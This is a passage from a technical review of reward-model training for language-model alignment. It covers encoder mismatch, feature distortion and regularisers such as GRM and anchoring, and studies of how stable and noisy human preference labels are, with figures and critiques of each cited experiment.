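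On a second dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. The gap at the end of training shrank as the data grew, and they estimate that mitigating it takes at least about 100,000 comparisons. This figure depends on the pair of models. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B ranked communion words even higher than the Gemma-based one did. The gap between it and the Llama-based model remained after 106,000 comparisons, and with the Skywork data it didn't narrow at all.

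The gap was also large in two reward models that other developers trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. However, their training method keeps the network able to generate text, which may also preserve the original differences between the language models. This result therefore doesn't show that ordinary reward training would leave the same gap with that much data.

A gap that shrinks with more comparisons behaves like the estimation error in the earlier theory. If the gap remains, one encoder could lack the features needed to represent people's preferences, but there are other explanations. The comparisons may cover single words poorly, since people mostly judge longer answers, and more comparisons of the usual kind would then help only slowly. Christian and colleagues also trained with low-rank adaptation, which limits how the network can change. They fixed the random seed, so their results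 don't show how much the gap would vary between training runs.

Comparing words across model families is also difficult because a word that is a single token in one model may be several in another. For their own training runs, Christian and colleagues compared only words that were single tokens in both vocabularies. In an earlier study, several of the same researchers found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens. But asking for the greatest thing in one word is far from ordinary use, and Christian and colleagues didn't train policies to test whether users would see the difference.

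### Policies trained with different reward models

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder version of the RewardBench benchmark. It also trains reward models on the same comparisons from different starting checkpoints, then uses them to train policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy always started as Tulu 3 8B SFT. Some reward models started from the same checkpoint, and others from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the reward models in the table had the same learning rate and made one pass through their comparisons.

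| Comparisons | Starting checkpoint of the reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Average task score, best-of-16 | Average task score, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork and Tulu | Tulu 3 8B SFT | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Skywork and Tulu | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Skywork and Tulu | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Tulu | Tulu 3 8B SFT | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu | Tulu 3 8B SFT | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
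| Tulu | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models did better on the benchmark and in best-of-16 selection, but they produced worse policies. The policy averaged 54.1 before PPO, and training with the reward model that scored highest on the benchmark raised that by only 0.4 points. A deliberately poor reward model built on Tulu, which scored 42.0 on the benchmark, produced a policy that averaged 56.4, as good as the best Llama-based result.

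Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same lineage as the policy. They recommend reusing the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than the model itself. They don't establish why lineage matters. One possible reason is that PPO, unlike best-of-16 selection, can move the policy toward responses that the reward model scores inaccurately.

Another possible reason is the scale of the rewards, which affects PPO but not best-of-16 selection. Malik and colleagues repeated the PPO runs of the Llama-based models with β reduced from 0.05 to 0.0325, and the gap remained. Reducing β by this much is equivalent to multiplying the rewards by about 1.5, so the result doesn't rule out a larger difference in scale.

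The rule about lineage may not always hold. In the helpfulness experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, the policy was a PaLM 2 model and the reward models were T5 models, an entirely different lineage. Yet with the largest single reward models, weakening the KL penalty from 0.3 to 0.025 raised the evaluator's average reward from 0.76 to 2.32. However, that reward measured helpfulness, while Malik and colleagues measured performance on tasks such as mathematics and coding.

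Both checkpoints in the table come from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the experiment varies the fine-tuning rather than the pretraining. Malik and colleagues limited their PPO runs to reward models that use the same tokenizer as the policy, because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement.

In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) trained policies with reward models from other families. Their main aim was to predict the policy that a new reward model would produce, using policies already trained on other reward models. One test used five small reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which are built on Llama or Qwen3 models but trained on the same preference data. A weighted sum of their rewards explained 87% of the variation in the reward of the series' 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Reward models from other groups explained 55%. Shared preference data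 can thus make reward models built on different pretrained models fairly similar on average, though the unexplained 13% of the variation may include differences on the responses that a policy learns to exploit.

Policies trained on different reward models can also be more alike than the reward models themselves. Hamidieh and colleagues trained one policy on each of ten public reward models from different groups, always starting from Qwen3 0.6B. They tried to reconstruct each reward model's scores from those of the other nine, and did the same for the policies, using the log ratio of each policy's probabilities to the starting model's. The reconstructions explained a median of 50% of the variation for the reward models and 88% for the policies.

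This could mean that reinforcement learning turns different rewards into similar changes in behaviour. But all ten policies started from the same small model, and low-rank adaptation limited how they could change. The ten reward models also differed in their training data, so the result doesn't show how much changing only the reward model's pretrained base would alter a policy.

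## Movement of the encoder during reward training

Reward training usually changes the encoder, even if the developer never replaces the pretrained language model, because the developer adds a new head with random weights and trains both the head and the model on the comparisons. The comparisons cover far fewer kinds of text than pretraining, so training can improve the features of texts like those in the comparisons while making them less consistent with the features of other texts. Researchers call this feature distortion.

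### How fitting a new head distorts the features

Suppose a pretrained encoder outputs a single feature, correctness, which is the sum of a response's factual accuracy a and the accuracy c of its computer code. The labellers' true reward is twice this feature, so they value both kinds of accuracy equally. In the stored comparisons, responses differ in factual accuracy but never in code. If the developer freezes the encoder and trains only the head, the head's weight will approach 2 with enough comparisons. The model then also scores code correctly, although no labeller compared any.

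Now suppose the developer trains everything, starting from a head weight v of 0. Write the encoder's output as

h = b_a × a + b_c × c

where both coefficients start at 1. In each training step, v changes in proportion to b_a, and b_a changes in proportion to v. With very small steps, b_a² − v² therefore keeps its initial value of 1. Training ends when v × b_a = 2, the correct weight for factual accuracy, which gives v ≈ 1.25 and b_a ≈ 1.60. No comparison varies in code accuracy, so b_c stays at 1, and a unit of code accuracy is now worth 1.25 points instead of 2.

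This model predicts the training comparisons as well as the one with the frozen encoder. But if one response is 1.2 units better than another in code and 1 unit worse in facts, the model scores it 0.5 points lower, when it should score 0.4 points higher. The error occurs because the two coefficients moved by different amounts. If both had risen to 1.60, the model would have scored code correctly too.

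Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, prove a general version of this for networks with two linear layers and a squared-error loss. Fine-tuning leaves the features unchanged in directions that the training inputs don't cover. To be accurate in those directions, the network needs a head close to the ideal one for the pretrained features. A random head usually starts far from that ideal, and because its updates are linked to those of the features, moving it also changes the features in the covered directions. The fine-tuned network therefore gets at least some inputs wrong.

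The theorem gives a lower limit on the error throughout training, so stopping early doesn't avoid the problem. The limit is higher when the initial head is further from the ideal one. The theorem doesn't cover the Bradley–Terry loss, which reward models use, although in the example with facts and code this loss leads to the same end point as squared error.

Kumar and colleagues tested the prediction on image classifiers, using ten test sets that differed from the training images. In one case they trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. The table gives average accuracies.

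| Training method | Images like the training data | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and head together | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only, encoder frozen | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then both together | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Fitting the head first makes it change less in later training, so the features change less too. In the example with facts and code, the head would already have a weight of 2, and further training would change nothing. On one dataset of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. Fitting the head first made both distances almost 20 times smaller.

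Full fine-tuning is sometimes more accurate than training with a frozen encoder. With a weaker pretrained model, it reached 71% accuracy on shifted animal photographs, compared with 66% for the frozen encoder. It was also more accurate, by 92.3% to 82.7%, on a test set built to resemble the training images closely. Feature distortion is a problem when the pretrained features are good and the new inputs are very different from the training data.

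### Keeping the encoder able to generate text

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, try to limit distortion by giving the encoder a second task. Their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) keeps the layer that the language model used to predict the next token. This layer and the new reward head read the same hidden states, and training minimises

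L = (1 − α) L_reward + α L_text

where L_reward is the Bradley–Terry loss. Yang and colleagues tried three versions of L_text and found the simplest one the most reliable:

L_text = −log σ(β log π(chosen | x))

π is the probability that the text-generating layer gives to the chosen response. If log π is −100 and β is 0.1, the text loss is about 10, which adds 0.1 to the total loss at the default α of 0.01. By comparison, the reward loss is 0.69 for a model that gives both responses the same score.

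Yang and colleagues derive the text losses from the problem of training a reward model against a policy that seeks out high rewards. The derivation uses the relationship behind DPO, in which the reward determines the best policy. But they replace that policy with the separate text-generating layer, which the reward doesn't determine. The derivation therefore motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

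The reward models were built on Gemma 2B, trained on comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data, and tested on held-out comparisons and two other datasets.

| Training comparisons | Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen encoder | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| 8,000 | Standard training | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |
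| 40,000 | Frozen encoder | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000 | Standard training | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Frozen encoder | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 400,000 | Standard training | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

GRM improves on standard training in every column, and with 40,000 or more comparisons the gains are larger on the other two datasets than on Unified-Feedback. There is weaker evidence that it does so by preventing distortion. Kumar and colleagues predict that training the encoder gives higher accuracy than freezing it on the source dataset and lower accuracy elsewhere. Standard training shows this pattern only on HHH-Alignment with 8,000 comparisons. With more data, it is more accurate than the frozen encoder on all three datasets, yet GRM still improves on it. Learning to generate the chosen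 responses may itself teach the encoder something about what people prefer. The text loss also doesn't directly limit how far the encoder moves, since the hidden states can change a lot as long as the chosen responses remain probable.

GRM improved RewardBench scores more when there was less training data. With Mistral 7B and 40,000 comparisons, GRM with a linear reward head scored 78.3, against 68.2 for standard training and 69.3 for an ensemble of three reward models. With 400,000 comparisons, the scores were 79.5, 76.3 and 76.6, respectively.

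Yang and colleagues also used the reward models to select responses and train policies, and scored the results with a separate "gold" reward model. In best-of-n selection with up to 405 responses, the Mistral-based GRM raised the gold score by about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the standard reward model. They then ran PPO without a KL penalty, which makes it easy for the policy to exploit errors in the reward model. With the standard reward model, the gold score began to fall early in training, but with GRM it kept rising. The gold model was also built on Mistral 7B and trained on Unified-Feedback, so the test can't reveal errors it shares with the models it scored.

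### Anchoring the features of a model trained on weak labels

A more direct approach is to penalise the distance between the new features and the pretrained ones. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests this in weak-to-strong generalisation, where a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. This setting stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems whose work they can't reliably judge.

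They split each preference dataset in two. A small reward model, the teacher, learns from the original labels in one half and then labels the other half with probabilities. A larger reward model, the student, learns only from these probabilities. If the teacher gives response A a probability q of being preferred and the student gives it p, the loss is

L_weak = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

Le and colleagues then test both models, without further training, on the source dataset and two others of the same broad kind. Three of the datasets are about helpfulness and three are about harmlessness. The teachers have 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the students have 8 billion, all from the Llama or Qwen family.

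Three scores, all in percentage points of accuracy, describe how well the student does:

- The raw gain is the student's accuracy on the source dataset minus the teacher's.
- The out-of-distribution gain is the same difference on another dataset.
- The net transfer score is the out-of-distribution gain minus any accuracy by which the student falls short of the teacher on the source.

The anchoring method keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained student. For a response with T tokens and hidden states of d numbers, it measures

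D = (1 / (T d)) × Σ ‖h_t − h_t⁰‖², summed over the tokens t

where h_t is the student's final-layer hidden state at token t and h_t⁰ is the frozen copy's. The student minimises L_weak + λ(D_A + D_B), where D_A and D_B are the distances for the two responses. The frozen copy adds about 14% to the training time, and the developer discards it afterwards.

The following results are for Llama students trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. The confidence method adds a loss that encourages confident predictions. In SEAM, the strong model writes reasons that help the weak model choose labels.

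| Method | Raw gain | Out-of-distribution gain | Net transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1.71 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Confidence method | −2.12 | 8.06 | 5.94 |
| SEAM | −15.67 | 9.95 | −5.72 |
| Anchoring | 3.57 | 8.19 | 8.19 |

Across all datasets and both model families, anchoring was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. This count overstates its advantage on new datasets. Twelve of the comparisons concern the source dataset, where the anchored students never fell below their teachers. Their net transfer score therefore always equals their out-of-distribution gain, so one good result on a new dataset can count twice. When only accuracy on the other datasets is compared, anchoring was best in 11 of 24 cases and SEAM in 7.

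Compared with standard training, anchoring raised accuracy on average by about 0.9 points on the other datasets and 1.1 points on the source. The similar gain on the source suggests that anchoring also stops the student from copying the teacher's mistakes, since preventing feature distortion alone should help mainly on the other datasets.

Most of the loss of accuracy on new datasets isn't due to weak labels. Strong models trained on the source's original labels were on average 5.22 points less accurate on another dataset than models trained on that dataset's own labels. The gap was 5.45 points for anchored students and 6.37 points for students with standard training.

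When Le and colleagues trained the Qwen models on HelpSteer3, the anchored student was 2.61 points less accurate than its weak teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, while the student with standard training was only 0.04 points behind. Anchoring still had the better net transfer score (−2.61 against −3.10), because standard training also lost 3.06 points on HelpSteer3. Stronger anchoring and anchoring at middle layers did not fix the anchored student's shortfall on Anthropic's data. Even a strong model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels reached 58.4%, below the teacher's 59.4%.

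HelpSteer3 and Anthropic's dataset differ in more than their prompts. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's dataset. HelpSteer3 uses graded preferences from several annotators, while Anthropic's labels are simple choices between two responses. UltraFeedback, the third helpfulness dataset, derives its preferences from GPT-4 ratings. The same pair of responses could therefore receive different labels in different datasets. A student that had learned HelpSteer3's labelling rule perfectly would still appear to make errors on the other datasets, and restricting its encoder could not correct them. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't separate these causes or show that feature movement is the only one.

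### The smallest movement is not the best

Le and colleagues varied the strength of anchoring for the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3. Standard training corresponds to λ = 0.

| λ | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| 10⁻³ | 76.7% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| 10⁻² | 76.6% | 58.2% | 70.2% |

The strongest penalty kept the hidden states closest to the pretrained ones but gave lower accuracy than λ = 10⁻⁴ on all three datasets. Since 10⁻⁴ was the weakest penalty tested, an even weaker one might work better.

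Other ways of limiting training helped less consistently. Penalising changes in the network's weights, instead of its hidden states, gave a larger gain over the teacher on UltraFeedback (9.03 points, against 7.93 for anchoring) but a smaller one on Anthropic's data (4.16 against 8.19). Stopping early and using a smaller low-rank adaptation both beat standard training on the two new datasets but did worse than anchoring. Moving the trained weights halfway back to their pretrained values left the student 17.2 points below its teacher on HelpSteer3, which suggests that distance from the pretrained model is not what matters.

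To check whether anchoring preserves useful information, Le and colleagues froze the trained encoders and fitted a new linear head to each, using HelpSteer3's original labels. Accuracy on Anthropic's data was 55.1% with the features from standard training and 60.0% with the anchored ones. On UltraFeedback the difference was smaller, 69.3% against 70.3%. The anchored features therefore predict preferences better, at least with a linear head. These accuracies are stronger evidence than the distances, because features can stay close to the pretrained ones and still predict preferences poorly.

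### Hidden states of very different lengths

Training can also change the length, or norm, of the hidden states. With a linear head, doubling a hidden state's length without changing its direction doubles the reward. Such growth lowers the Bradley–Terry loss on comparisons that the model already ranks correctly. For example, raising the chosen response's lead from 3 to 6 points lowers the loss from 0.049 to 0.002 without changing the ranking. An unfamiliar response that produces a very long hidden state can then receive an extreme reward.

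Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that excessive variation in these lengths is the main source of overoptimisation. An overoptimised reward model fits its training data ever better but becomes less accurate on new inputs. Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty when the rewards in a training batch don't add up to zero. If four responses have rewards of 50, 1, 0 and −1, the sum is 50, and the penalty pushes the outlier down. But rewards of 50 and −50 add up to zero, so the penalty does not strictly limit the spread of rewards. Eisenstein and colleagues used a similar penalty in their ensembles.

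Hong and colleagues tested reward models on new responses to the training prompts, on new prompts, on responses from new language models, and on new prompts and new language models together. The penalty improved robustness in all four cases. A single synthetic reward model provided all the labels in place of human labellers. Because the labelling rule stays the same, the test isolates input shift better than the comparison between datasets by Le and colleagues.

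With 8-billion-parameter models, the penalty raised accuracy by more than 5% on complex preference tasks. A policy trained with the resulting reward model gained 7% in win rate on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, while its answers became 40% shorter. These improvements alone don't show that the lengths of the hidden states caused the original errors. The penalty acts on the rewards, so it could help by removing extreme rewards, with the change in the hidden states as a side effect. A better test would rescale every hidden state to the same length and let the head's weights grow to compensate.

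Zhu and colleagues' guarantee requires an upper limit on these lengths. Discouraging outliers in training batches may lower the lengths in practice, but it doesn't limit them for responses outside those batches.

### From a small movement to a small error

As with a replaced encoder, the effect on a response's score depends on how far the response's features move and on the head's weights. If the features barely move, the score stays close to what the same head would give the pretrained features. That limits the true error only if the head scores the pretrained features accurately. In Yang and colleagues' reward models with frozen encoders, the features didn't move at all, but these models had the lowest accuracy on the source dataset at every training set size.

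The anchoring loss doesn't provide the required limit on distance either, because it averages over the training responses and doesn't cover new ones. Even a small average change per feature can add up to a large change in the hidden state. With 4,096 features and a mean squared change of 0.01 in each, the hidden state moves by 6.4. If the head's weight vector has length 1, the score could then change by as much as 6.4 points.

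Kumar and colleagues prove that fitting the head first removes the error on shifted inputs when the pretrained features are perfect. They could not prove an upper limit on the error for imperfect features. None of the regularisers for reward models has a proven limit either.

Under the conditions given earlier, a developer could recover the guarantee for a fixed encoder by freezing the encoder after regularised training and fitting a new linear head on a separate set of comparisons. The linear heads that Le and colleagues fitted to frozen encoders give an idea of how much performance this would lose. With the anchored Llama encoder, the new head reached 75.2% on HelpSteer3, compared with 77.6% for the original anchored reward model.

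## Changing preferences, noise and disagreement among labellers

Freezing the encoder and fitting a new head restores the guarantee only if the same weights θ produced all the labels. While a developer collects comparisons, the labellers, their instructions and the systems they judge can all change. Some changes in the labels reflect what people now prefer, while others are errors or side effects of how the developer collects the data.

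### Why the same comparison can get a different label

A labeller may revise their judgement after learning something new. For example, they may prefer a confident answer about a medicine on Monday, then read about its side effects and prefer a more cautious answer on Friday.

**Fatigue.** A tired labeller may skim the responses or pick one at random. If a labeller answers a share λ of comparisons at random and would otherwise choose A with probability p, the probability of A becomes

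p′ = (1 − λ) p + λ/2

If a labeller prefers A with probability p = 0.73 but answers at random with probability λ = 0.5, the probability p′ that they choose A is about 0.62. Because p′ never falls below 0.5 for any λ, random answers alone can't make most labels favour B. Fatigue could do so if, for example, it made labellers prefer the response that is quicker to read and that response was B.

New instructions can change labels even when labellers' own tastes stay the same. For example, if a developer tells labellers to mark down unnecessary length, their label for a pair of answers can switch immediately from the longer one to the shorter one.

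Pooled preferences can change when the mix of labellers changes, even if no individual's preferences do. Something similar happens among chatbot users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analysed conversations from Bing Copilot and WildChat and found clear trends in the user population's behaviour, most of which came from new users, while individuals changed comparatively little. The study covers what people use chatbots for, not which answers they prefer.

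Some preference datasets take their labels from a language model, so updating that model can change the labels even if people's preferences haven't changed. Replacing people with a model can have a larger effect. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to play the part of each participant and rank four language models based on that person's conversations with them. GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite in 40.1% of trials, compared with 25% by chance, but its estimates of the models' overall popularity correlated at 0.99 with the human ones. An AI labeller can therefore match people's preferences on average and still give different labels in most individual cases.

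Someone who uses an assistant every day may come to like its style or adopt opinions it keeps repeating. Their new labels are then sincere, but the system helped to produce them.

### What repeated comparisons can tell apart

If the dataset has only one label per comparison, the developer sees how often labellers choose A but not whether the same person would choose A again. Repeated comparisons supply this information. If a labeller chooses A with probability p each time, and the two answers are independent, they match with probability

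p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 0.73, this is about 61%. The table shows how often two answers would match under each of the toy model's three explanations for an even split between A and B.

| Explanation for the even split | Same person, same session | Same person, before and after | Two people, same session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two equal camps | 61% | 61% | 50% |
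| One group that changes between sessions | 61% | 39% | 61% |

A developer needs dates and labeller identifiers to compute the figures in the last two columns. Labellers who judge the same comparison twice may remember their first answer, which would make them look more consistent than they are. Researchers therefore mix the repeated comparisons with others and change the order of the responses.

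Repeating comparisons is a weak test for small changes in preferences. If the probability of choosing A moves from p₁ to p₂, the average match rate within sessions exceeds the match rate across sessions by exactly (p₁ − p₂)². If the weights move from (2, 1) to (1.8, 1.2), for example, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.65, but the match rates differ by only 0.7 percentage points. Detecting that difference takes tens of thousands of repeats. A developer could detect the same change with a few hundred labels per session by comparing how often labellers choose A. But this check fails when some people move towards A and others towards B, because the changes cancel in the average.

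Repeats also don't show why an answer changed. For that, the developer needs other records.

| Cause | Data that can reveal it | What the old labels are still good for |
|---|---|---|
| Revised judgement | Repeats in different sessions, with the labeller's reasons | Describing earlier preferences |
| Fatigue | Position in the session, breaks, and repeats early and late in a session | Everything, if the labeller was alert at the time |
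| New instructions | The version of the instructions for each label | The question in the old instructions |
| New mix of labellers | Labeller identifiers | The same people's preferences, after reweighting |
| New AI labeller | The model version, and labels from both versions on the same comparisons | Depends on which version agrees better with people |
| Influence by the system | Dates, amount of use, and a similar group without access | Possibly a record of preferences before the influence |

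If a developer hires a new team of labellers and rewrites the instructions on the same day, even complete records can't show which change affected the labels. Having some of the old team work with the new instructions would separate the two effects.

### Repeated choices about kidney patients

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependants and the years of life a transplant would add. These features are known and fixed, so a change in an encoder can't explain a change in the answers.

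Participants had up to two weeks to complete as many as five sessions of 60 comparisons each. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the features in a new random order and the patients randomly placed left or right. In two of the six, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In another two, two features favoured each patient and four were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient.

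The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks. Of the 404, 318 completed at least four sessions and 132 completed all five. People who drop out may answer less carefully, so the sample could look more consistent than the public.

Response instability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated comparison that differ from their more common answer. It averaged between 6% and 20%, depending on the comparison, and was lowest for the two comparisons with the fewest trade-offs. These percentages understate how often two of a person's answers differ. Someone who chooses one patient eight times out of ten has an instability of 20%, but 16 of the 45 possible pairs of their answers (36%) differ.

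The measure pools repeats from the same session with repeats from different sessions, so it can't separate noise from a change in preferences. Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability isn't just random noise, because it was higher when participants found a comparison difficult, used more features or took longer to answer. However, they define a difficult comparison as one where the two patients' estimated scores are close, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts more changed answers in these cases even if preferences stay constant. Two answers to the same comparison would differ 39% of the time for a score difference of 1, but only 9% of the time for a difference of 3.

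Model instability is a measure of whether the rule behind a person's answers has changed. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate logistic model to each participant's 60 answers in each session. They then had the models from two sessions predict the answers to 10,000 random comparisons and calculated

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

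If two models agree on 90% of the comparisons and chance would give 50%, the stability is 0.8. Stability was lower for sessions further apart, but the relationship was weak (rank correlation −0.12). Two models fitted to 60 answers each will disagree somewhat even if the person's preferences haven't changed. The decline with time is better evidence of real change, because the estimation error from fitting to so few answers doesn't depend on the gap between sessions.

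A participant can be stable on one measure and unstable on the other. Someone who weighs many features the same way every time may still switch answers on close comparisons, and someone who changes the weight of some features may still give the same answers to all six repeated comparisons. Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median of each measure and found that 147 were stable on both, 153 were unstable on both, 49 had stable responses but unstable models, and 55 had unstable responses but stable models.

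In both groups with stable responses, people came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. The group that was unstable on both measures kept using many features, and the importance it gave them changed the most. Keswani and colleagues report that this change grew strongly over time (r = 0.74), but they measure it as a running total of squared changes, which cannot decrease.

They then tested how well models could predict the answers. Small neural networks, each trained on one person's answers using the Bradley–Terry loss, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on everyone's answers, though this model made more errors in every group. Inconsistent answers are hard to predict even if the preferences behind them are constant, so these gaps don't show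 that preferences changed.

A more direct test was to train the neural network on one session and measure its error in later ones. For the group that was unstable on both measures, error grew significantly with the number of comparisons since training when the training data came from session 1, 3 or 4, but not when it came from session 2 (p = 0.06). A separate regression on the logarithm of the number of comparisons allows a comparison between groups. The table gives the slopes. The unstable group's slope is the sum of the common term and the group's own term.

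| Training session | Stable on both measures | Unstable on both measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.023 |

If the logarithm is natural, a slope of 0.012 means that the error rate rises by about 3 percentage points when the number of comparisons since training grows tenfold. The slopes for the stable group are significant for the first three sessions but not for the fourth. When session 2 was the training data, error grew faster in the stable group than in the unstable one. In the two mixed groups, the slopes ranged from −0.005 to 0.025 and showed no clear pattern.

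Predictions generally got worse as the days passed, but the effect was small and uneven. The growing error could mean that preferences changed, or only that people answered later sessions less carefully. Training on a late session and predicting an early one would help to distinguish the two. If preferences changed, error should grow with the time between sessions, whichever session the model was trained on, whereas if people only became less careful, early answers should be easier to predict than late ones.

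The participants were also laypeople making hypothetical choices about a difficult moral question, so the rate at which they changed their answers may not apply to people who compare chatbot responses.

### Repeated judgements of language models

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small repeat test with chatbot responses. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

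The other 32% included reversals and cases where participants said the second time that the answers were about the same. If the 75 comparisons were independent, a 95% interval would run from about 57% to 79%, but the uncertainty is greater because only ten people took part. The result could also occur without any change in preferences. A person who chooses one answer with a constant probability of 0.8 makes the same choice both times in 68% of cases, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Repeating comparisons within the first session would have shown how much of the disagreement was present from the start.

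The researchers responded by training and testing their reward model only on the stronger preferences. This makes the labels more reliable but removes many close comparisons, so the model's accuracy of 72.8% doesn't measure how well it handles close comparisons.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, and their ratings were highly stable when the same pair came back after a long delay in reverse order. Labellers' preferences could still be much less stable, because people can be more consistent on easier questions, and rating similarity doesn't require deciding which response is better.

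Kirk and colleagues collected data over a much longer period. In 2023, participants from many countries described in a few sentences how they wanted an AI system to behave. About two years later, 530 of the original 1,500 returned and reread their descriptions. The share of this group using language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, but 92.0% agreed that their description still reflected their preferences. When given the chance to edit it, 46.8% did, mostly making small changes. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants.

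Asking people whether they still agree with their own words makes it easy to say yes. Broad statements can also stay the same while the choices those statements are supposed to guide change. For example, someone may want "clear and honest answers" in both years but expect more detail from a clear answer in the second.

In the same study, participants talked to four language models, then rated each one on a scale and ranked them all. The highest-rated model was also ranked first in 68.8% of trials. In the rest, the two methods gave different favourites for the same person and the same conversations, within minutes. A developer who switches from ratings to rankings could mistake this difference for a change in preferences.

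### Fatigue and shared working conditions

Fatigue is easiest to measure when each question has a correct answer. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) examines CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each labelled 200 small photographs as, for example, a cat or a truck. Accuracy averaged 94.9%, but 18 workers' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second half of the session. If every worker had a constant accuracy of 94.9%, chance would produce only one or two such drops.

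One of the 18 workers was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs and then deteriorated sharply. Another fell to about 15% accuracy for a short stretch and then recovered completely. Other workers labelled the same images accurately, so difficult photographs don't explain the drops. Nine of the 18 passed the attention checks, which shows that the checks can miss a decline.

Large declines were nevertheless rare, affecting 0.7% of the workers. They could be more common among labellers for reward models, because comparing two long responses is more tiring than recognising a truck, but CIFAR-10H can't show that. Mou and colleagues also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly ruled out cancer in 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

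Individual lapses matter less if they occur at different times and push the labels in different directions. The problem is harder when working conditions affect many labellers in the same way. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful or distressing work could lead raters to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation. This is a hypothesis, and they have no data from raters. The evidence they cite on psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and they note that little is known about the people who rank chatbot responses.

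Their calculation shows why averaging wouldn't remove such a bias. Suppose a share f of the labels comes from raters under strain, and the strain raises the probability of choosing A by δ. If the original probability is p₀, the pooled one is

p̄ = p₀ + f δ

With p₀ = 0.50, f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, the probability that a labeller chooses A over B is 0.53. More labels from the same working conditions would only make the estimate of this probability more precise. A reward model that fits it gives A a lead of about 0.12 points. In reinforcement learning with a KL coefficient of 0.1, this lead multiplies the optimal policy's odds of writing A instead of B by e^1.2, or about 3.3.

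Correlation between raters reduces the information their labels provide. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and their labels have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the average bias, but it violates the independence assumption in Zhu and colleagues' proof and makes the error bound too optimistic if n counts every label.

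Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for shifts in the labels as sessions go on, as raters see more distressing prompts, and around changes to the instructions, the model or the rules of the company that employs the raters. Public datasets commonly include timestamps, but their rater identifiers are less reliable, and they usually lack records of workload, breaks and earlier tasks. Even with timestamps, a shift in the labels would not prove that strain was the cause, because the mix of prompts may also have changed.

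### Which preferences should a guarantee refer to?

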